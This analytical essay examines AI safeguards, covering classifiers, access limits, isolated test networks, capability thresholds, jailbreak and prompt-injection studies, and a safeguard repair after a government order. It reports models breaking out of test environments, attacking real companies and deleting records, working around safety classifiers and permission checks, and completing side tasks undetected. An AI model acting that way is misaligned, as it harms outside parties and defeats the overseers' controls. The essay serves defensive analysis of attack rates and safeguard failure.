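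Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage uses 40 per cent as much computing power as the model itself, and that the probe flags 2 per cent of exchanges. The second stage then adds an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 per cent to the computing power used, and the probe adds very little more. Anthropic puts the real total at roughly 1 per cent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models. In a month on another model's traffic, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

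The saving lets more attacks through, because an attack succeeds if either stage misses it. If the probe flags 99 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks 95 per cent of those, the system blocks about 94 per cent, slightly fewer than the second stage would block by itself. An attack normally has to beat every layer of a defence, so the two stages together count as one layer. The model's own refusal training provides a second.

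Any classifier depends on harmful exchanges looking different from harmless ones, and in biology they often don't. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Classifiers also protect partly because evading them can make the model less useful. Some successful attacks cut a model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32, when guessing would get about 25, so the attackers ended up with a poor assistant. But a much more capable model could lose as many points and still be helpful, so this protection will weaken as models improve, even if the classifier blocks the same share of attacks.

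A probe is fitted to one network, so a developer has to train a new one for each new model. This makes it a literal example of a safeguard designed around a current model, but unlike a fort's brick walls, it is revised at every release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Classifiers also can't block what they don't screen, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The models' greater ability did not cause that gap, but it made the gap more dangerous.

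### Access limits

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Access can also vary by topic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some queries to a less capable model, in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

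These access limits work if the vetting is sound, nobody steals the model, and outsiders cannot get the same ability elsewhere. The last condition holds only temporarily. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the leading closed models, and the gap had been shrinking. If the gap stays under a year, an access limit can keep outsiders from getting the same ability for less than a year.

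When an equally capable open model appears, restricting the original no longer keeps the ability from anyone. In practice, the protection may be lost less abruptly, because weaker open models will already have supplied part of the ability. The timing depends on how quickly the developers of open models catch up, which the developer imposing the limit has little control over. A jump in that developer's own model doesn't bring the date forward.

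### Closed test environments

To measure hacking ability, testers give a model a practice target on an isolated network. They normally switch off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, because they want to see everything it can do. The network's isolation may then be the only thing protecting the outside world.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and none of the exercises specified which systems it could attack.

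Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

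Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. If so, only the assumption about the network had failed. Anthropic withdrew this reading in September after more thorough tests. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Stronger hints that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. So the assumption that a model would stop if it found itself outside the exercise had also failed.

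The isolation failed completely rather than by degrees, because the machines were either connected or not. But the consequences depended on the model's ability, since a model with no hacking skill could have done little with the same connection. Even if testers make this mistake equally often each year, the average harm from each mistake will rise as models improve. The incidents also partly revealed an old weakness, since nobody noticed the January one for about seven months.

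Other cases fit the idea of a capability jump better, because the model itself got past the barrier. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The incident with fake identities that AISI reported was different, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

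A second layer would probably have helped. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, and that Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But the new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

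### The inability argument

Developers can do without most of these protections if a model cannot do the dangerous thing. Pulaski's engineers reasoned similarly that smoothbores on Tybee Island could not breach the fort's walls. Of the five safeguards, relying on a model's inability comes closest to relying on a wall with a fixed limit.

To make the argument, a developer describes a threat and identifies the skills it requires. Testers then set tasks that anyone with those skills should be able to do, and choose a score that would count as a warning. If the model scores below that level even with its refusals removed and experts trying to get its best performance, the developer concludes that it lacks the skills.

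The test tasks are usually easier than the real work they represent. Anthropic describes two of its biology tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of dangerous ability. A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot do one step cannot do the whole job, but a model with a high score may still fail at the next step. When a model saturates a test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, although the result does not show that it is dangerous. The developer then needs a harder test, a different kind of evidence, or other safeguards.

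In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applies the argument to biology with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.

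### Known weapons and a trial with novices

The argument no longer holds at CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's warning level of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It fell well short on a third test, about designing DNA, where it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic doubts that this test is a good guide to real-world success and intends to drop it.

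Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has passed CB-1, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had, and relies on classifiers, access controls and security against theft. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon.

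Being unable to rule something out does not show that it happens. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants how to do the five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus.

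Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). AI may have helped with individual steps. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the core tasks, and 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

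The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. At the lower rate they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

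Even so, the trial suggests that developers gave up the inability argument before the danger from novices was large. It began in June 2025, a month after Anthropic first deployed models with biology classifiers, and used models from that period. Their high test scores had not turned into much practical help. A wall is a poor comparison here, because passing a test does no damage and a cautious developer can respond before any harm occurs. But the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable, so nobody can infer from the trial how much they would help.

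### Novel weapons and expert judgement

For CB-2, Anthropic still makes the inability argument, but automated tests now do little to support it. In one test, models study RNA sequences and then design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people at the top of the field's American job market. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. It also exceeded the warning level on a test about the outer shells of viruses.

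Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, because of weaknesses experts saw when working with it. It rarely produced new ideas, offered over-optimistic plans until somebody challenged them, and sometimes misreported the findings of earlier research. Catching these errors took expertise that the model would have to replace. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 on a scale where 4 means the insight of a world-leading specialist. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, notes that most of the verdict depends on these human exercises.

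The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model with its refusal training removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, though it saw similar ones in the final model. If so, the exercise understated what the released model could do, which weakens the argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. In another, less reassuring exercise, biologists planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease with the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists in other fields.

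Human judgement is also hard to turn into a threshold. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the dangerous level of ability was better defined in hacking than in biology, where risk is harder to observe and measure. The next model, Mythos 5.2, scored modestly higher again, and Anthropic again found that it had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that finding but asks what higher number would have changed it. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance" if someone finds a way round the models' remaining weaknesses. His doubt seems right, because experts can report that a model still lacks judgement but have no scale for measuring how close it is to acquiring it.

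Recent models had also beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run these tests on Mythos 5.1. In the system card of 1 September, it concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, based on its staff's experience of working with the model and on seeing no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. When it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it again decided that the model did not cross its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Mowshowitz objected, pointing to METR's estimate of the pace of progress from a few days before. The securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold is dated 10 November, the day after the release.

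The case that a model would not cause a catastrophe by itself also rests partly on what the model cannot do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to act without their overseers noticing. It lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Less than three weeks later, the Mythos 5.1 card ranked that model among the best Anthropic had tested at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk at "low", having raised it from "very low" in August.

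In biology, at least, Anthropic restricted access to some research abilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1 more tightly than it had for weaker models, even though it maintained that neither had reached CB-2. If that judgement is slightly wrong, some protection will already be in place, but it will consist of the same classifiers and access limits and depend on the same assumptions.

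## Measured evidence on gradual and sudden failure

Researchers have measured both the gradual weakening expected of refusal training and the sudden loss of protection that a universal jailbreak can cause. Some used AI models as attackers, while others timed human experts or held public contests. Their results seem to conflict on whether a more capable model is harder to break.

### Six hundred pairings

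Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set AI models to attack one another in more than 600 pairings to measure how success depends on the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models. The researchers first removed their safety training, because a model that refuses harmful requests usually refuses to help attack another model too. The 29 targets included the original versions of the attackers and several closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

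Each attacker tried to make its target comply with the same 50 harmful requests from a standard test set. The attacker had up to 25 tries at each request with a given method, and a separate model judged the answers. A request counted as a success if any try worked, and the researchers kept the result of whichever method did best. The success rates therefore apply to a persistent attacker and would be lower with a single try.

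The researchers measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to engineering. Average success across all targets rose almost linearly with the attackers' scores. The strongest attacker scored 62 per cent. Targets' worst results improved slowly as their scores approached that level, and the attacks' success fell rapidly once targets' scores passed it. An S-shaped curve accounted for 83 per cent of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83), but only after the researchers left out four models.

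Those four were early models from Meta, three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3, and they resisted attacks far better than their scores implied. Llama 2 has a reputation for refusing some harmless requests, and Meta appears to have trained the smaller Llama 3 on invented attacks. Later Llama models returned to the trend. Leaving the four out makes the curve seem to fit better than it does. They also show that safety work can make a model much more resistant than the curve implies, and that a company can lose this advantage in later releases.

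The researchers also fitted a curve to each target separately, using its results against all the attackers. These curves fit the data less closely, with an average R² of about 0.6, and only about 0.3 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker scored lower than these two models, so the study covers only the bottom end of their curves, and any estimate of how they would hold up against a stronger attacker is an extrapolation.

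### From 21 to 63 per cent

Exam scores can't rise above 1, so going from 0.89 to 0.99 probably takes a bigger improvement than going from 0.20 to 0.30. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score *p* to its logit,

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. They convert the success rate in the same way and fit a straight line:

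logit(success) = *k* × gap + *c*.

The slope *k* measures how strongly success depends on the gap. The offset *c* measures how easily an attacker of equal ability can break the target, so a well-defended target has a low *c*. The fitted slopes for individual targets range from about 0.9 to 2.3. The example below uses a slope of 1.5 and an offset of zero, which are illustrative values that do not describe any particular model.

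Suppose the target scores 0.80, which is a logit of 1.39. An attacker scoring 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, so the gap is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.35, and converting back gives

1 ÷ (1 + e^1.35) ≈ 21 per cent.

An attacker scoring 0.85 has a logit of 1.73. The gap is now 0.35, and success rises to about 63 per cent. The table extends the example to other attackers and a stronger target.

| Attacker's score | Success against a target scoring 0.80 | Success against a target scoring 0.90 |
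|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.62 | 21% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 23% |
| 0.85 | 63% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 75% |

The curve rises gradually. The attacker's score has to go from 0.48 to 0.95, almost half the scale, for success against the weaker target to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. But attackers' tools improve one release at a time. If the best model available to them goes from 0.62 to 0.85 in a single release, the developer will see the success rate triple, and the safeguard will appear to have collapsed. An intermediate release at 0.70 would have given some warning.

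Even without that release, the developer had a warning that Fort Pulaski's garrison did not, because the safeguard was already visibly failing on 21 per cent of harmful requests. Many developers would regard that rate as a failure in itself for the most dangerous requests.

The study has other limits. Its percentages depend on the choice of requests. When the researchers repeated part of the study with 50 requests about catastrophic harms, every attacker succeeded more often, though the curves kept their shape. More effective attack methods worked across wider gaps and made the curve steeper, so a new method could raise success quickly without any change in exam scores. A weak model trained specially to attack others could do the same, though the researchers note that such models have so far done poorly against newer targets.

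### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The gap can change when either the attacker or the target changes. A deployed model keeps the same score while attackers' models improve, so the deployed model moves down its column of the table. In the study, the largest Llama 2, from July 2023, scored 0.32, and the best attacker, released fourteen months later, scored 0.62. On the illustrative curve, replacing the first attacker with the second raises the success rate against the 0.80 target from 4 to 21 per cent. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

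The AI Security Institute found that recent leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that keeps a model in service for a year may therefore have to defend it against attackers using equally capable models. But hacking ability may be a poor guide to how well one model can attack another. In the 600 pairings of attacker and target models, an attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion.

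A better target is harder to break. Replacing the target that scores 0.80 with one that scores 0.90 cuts the success rate of an attacker that scores 0.85 from 63 to 33 per cent. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace on the logit scale, the success rate does not change.

This is good for security but could make testing misleading. Developers ask people to try to break a model before release, but people do not improve as quickly as models do. Panfilov and colleagues assume an exam score of 0.898 for a human tester and forecast that human attacks will succeed less often as models pass that level. On the illustrative curve, this tester succeeds on 77 per cent of requests against the 0.80 target but only 24 per cent against a target scoring 0.95. An AI attacker that also scored 0.95 would succeed on half of requests against the stronger target. A developer who relied on the human tests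 would therefore see steady improvement and underestimate the best attackers. An existing weakness would suddenly become apparent when someone tried a stronger attacker.

An exam score is a crude measure of a human attacker, however, and the best human attackers have not fallen behind yet. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of attacks on leading companies' models by a team at the UK institute. Each time the defenders made progress, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. People can apply what they learn from one request to the next, which the AI attackers in the 600 pairings mostly could not do. Human attackers can also use AI tools, so it may be a mistake to treat their ability as fixed.

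### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). These attacks reliably produced forbidden answers, with accuracy close to that of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

The time needed to find ways past AI safeguards had risen steeply in some cases. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

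Once the expert had a working attack, the first model complied with 98 per cent of the harmful requests and the second with 89 per cent. The newer safeguard had a much wider margin but was nearly as brittle. A developer watching only the success rate might see little warning for most of the seven hours before the safeguard failed on nearly the whole class of requests. Panfilov's smooth curve instead shows the average over many requests, each of which may need a new approach from the attacker.

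Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Davies calls the time taken to break a model "a pretty rough metric". Differences between companies could explain part of the rise. Among more recent models, one company's model took 30 minutes to break on biological requests and another's took five hours.

The variation within a single model was even larger. One model's safeguards held for five hours against requests involving biological misuse, but only ten minutes against other kinds of harmful request. Companies put most of their effort into biology, where there are also fewer harmless uses to protect. This difference helps explain why a developer can report strong safeguards on the day of a release while people online post examples of the same model complying with harmful requests.

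Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals or switch off the classifiers around it, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded. The institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. However, the weaker of the two companies' closed models lasted only half an hour.

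### Ability and effort

The AI Security Institute found that a model's ability explains little of its resistance to attack. It used attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents from six companies misbehave, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies sees a slight tendency for more capable models to resist more, but attributes the large gains to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training. The institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the system monitoring it is weaker and cannot follow what is happening.

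A later contest gave almost the same figure. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a correlation of −0.31 between a model's GPQA score and attackers' success, which gives 0.096 when squared. The contest covered only 13 models, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a fairly strong effect of ability or with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attackers succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, attackers succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 0.5 per cent on Opus, 1.0 per cent on Sonnet and 1.3 per cent on Haiku.

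More recent tests also show wide differences between frontier models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 for every domain, or $24 for hacking alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

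Those prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test. A skilled team may still break a model that withstands automated attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's attackers took about six hours that spring to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

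A newer model can also be less resistant to attack than its predecessor. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried two kinds of attack on three models and measured the share of attempts that at least four of five judges ruled harmful. The rate was 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, but 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. On the less resource-intensive kind of attack, the rate rose from 0.42 per cent for Fable 5 to 7.63 per cent for Fable 5.1. This increase did not require attackers to improve, and a developer that assumed each release would be as resistant as the last would have missed it.

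### How both findings can be true

The offset *c* in the formula allows both a model's ability and the effort spent defending it to matter. In an example with invented offsets, the attacker again scores 0.85 and the slope is 1.5. One company has a heavily defended model that scores 0.80, with an offset of −2. Another has a better model that scores 0.90 but is poorly defended, with an offset of +1. The attacker succeeds on 19 per cent of requests against the first and 58 per cent against the second. Each model would become harder to break if its score rose and its safeguards stayed as good, but somebody comparing the two companies would conclude that ability does not help, or even that it hurts.

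Contests compare models from different companies, so differences in safety effort can hide an effect of ability. In the 600 pairings, such differences may instead exaggerate the effect. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions but could not equalise the targets' training. The more capable targets were mostly newer, and their developers had probably done more safety work, so some of the resistance that the study attributes to ability may be due to effort. The findings on attackers are less exposed to this problem, because each target faced many attackers while its own safeguards stayed the same.

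In this example, the heavily defended model still follows the curve, and the attack success rate is back at 63 per cent once an attacker scores about 0.96. The developer has gained the time attackers take to improve from 0.85 to 0.96, which may be long or short. Real models with very strong safeguards may behave differently. The four early Llama models fitted the curve poorly, and nobody has published a similar set of pairings for a current model with its classifiers switched on.

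### Ten tries at a prompt injection

The record for prompt injection is longer. In the form that matters most for AI agents, an attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. Bengio and colleagues plot the attack success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

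Success rates in the newer contest look far lower. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on the 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Rates by model ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the difference comes from counting single attempts instead of sets of ten. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, at least one of ten succeeds with probability

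1 − (1 − *q*)^10.

If tries are independent and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 5 per cent. At 8.5 per cent a try, it is about 59 per cent. The older figure of one-half corresponds to 6.7 per cent a try, which is within the contest's range. The best models of late 2025 seem to have been much better than that, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the contest's rules differed from those of the developers' tests.

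Real attempts are not independent. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. The model's weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, where an attacker could expect to succeed much more often than the average rate.

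In the same contest, the number of successful attacks on each of the 13 models rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which is gradual failure. For several models, though, the success rate increased partway through. For two of these, the open models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the sharp increases coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked almost unchanged in many situations. One participant's nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models, in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The attackers had found a weakness that many of the models shared, and the models had not changed during the contest.

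Shared weaknesses matter most when the best-defended model has them. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that falls back on a rival's model when its own fails may therefore be exposed to what engineers call common mode failure, in which the same flaw defeats both models.

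Newer models resist the old attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed against 16 per cent of the collected attacks, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement may not last, because nobody designed these attacks for Gemini 3 Pro. Other defences stopped every attack in reported tests but failed when attackers adapted to them.

### What each study counts

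The studies also differ in their units.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | Harmful requests that succeed within about 25 tries | Rises smoothly with the attacker's advantage |
| AI Security Institute | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes to more than 7 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | $58 to more than $14,000 |
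| Bengio and colleagues | Prompt injections that succeed within ten tries | About half |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single attempts at prompt injection that succeed | 0.5 to 8.5 per cent |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* | Single attempts at a jailbreak that succeed | 2.7 to 8.2 per cent |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Fable 5 let through 2.72 per cent of single attempts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Another safeguard may stop 999 attempts in 1,000 but fail on one that an attacker can reuse. For a developer worried about sudden failure, the time or cost of finding a universal jailbreak is probably the more useful measure, because it gives some indication of the safety margin. An average success rate is better for tracking gradual decline.

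None of the measures includes how much harm each success causes, so none would show a model becoming more dangerous. The AI Security Institute also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be inaccurate or unusable by a novice.

Even two studies that use the same unit may not be comparable. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) point out in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that most attacks have several adjustable settings and that success rates vary substantially with those settings. Researchers usually report only a few combinations. After testing two families of attack on three open models, Maple and colleagues recommend publishing both the success rate and how much it varies across settings. Until that is common, a difference of a few percentage points between studies is weak evidence that a safeguard has improved or worsened.

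## Repairing or replacing a safeguard in time

An attack success rate describes a safeguard on the day of the test. The harm that follows also depends on how quickly the developer can repair the weakness, and whether anyone can repair it at all. The best-documented repair so far is to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, withdrew three days later because of a US government order, and restored on 1 July.

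### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before launch the company moved in staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. It also deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and that the really harmful ones score above 70. Blocking everything above 70 leaves no margin, because an attacker who can disguise a request well enough to lower its score by 20 points can get some harmful requests through. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead, the same disguise works only for requests that would have scored below 60, which are mostly harmless. However, the classifier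 then also blocks ordinary users' requests that score between 40 and 70. A universal jailbreak is roughly like a much better disguise, one that lowers any request's score by 60 points and so gets harmful requests past even the lower threshold.

Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This was feasible partly because the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, so a false alarm gives the user a lower-quality reply rather than none.

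The safeguards did well in most tests before launch. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, Xander Davies, who leads the attack team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on launch day that his team had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. In two more days, the team extended the attack to some tasks with several steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

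A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have "liberated" the model that week. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that a model's classifiers keep running even when someone gets past its own refusals, and that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5.

### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about a different bypass. Press accounts gathered in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) disagree about whether the government had asked Amazon to look for one. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one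 of them.

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 the next afternoon. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

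The two sides give different accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. Both accounts could be largely true, since officials may have spent hours asking for a fix without showing anyone a written case. Semafor also reported that people in government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

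Critics mostly objected to the method. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. That would be harmful, because developers can repair only the weaknesses that someone reports. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the eventual end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

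### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. Negotiation took up much of that time, and Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so the repair took at most nineteen days and probably much less.

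Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But the 99 per cent figure covers only the technique as Amazon described it, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations, which a determined attacker would try next.

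The company also warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even a small increase could matter. If people make a million coding requests a day, ten of those requests use the bypass, and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5 per cent of the rest, it causes about 5,000 extra false alarms a day to stop ten attempts. Some of those false alarms will interrupt programmers who are trying to make their software safer.

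### How often and how much

Anthropic's evidence suggests that stopping the bypass wasn't worth what it took. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. So an attacker gained nothing by getting past Fable 5's safeguards in this way. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but other people can repeat them on public models, and neither Amazon nor the government has published anything that contradicts them.

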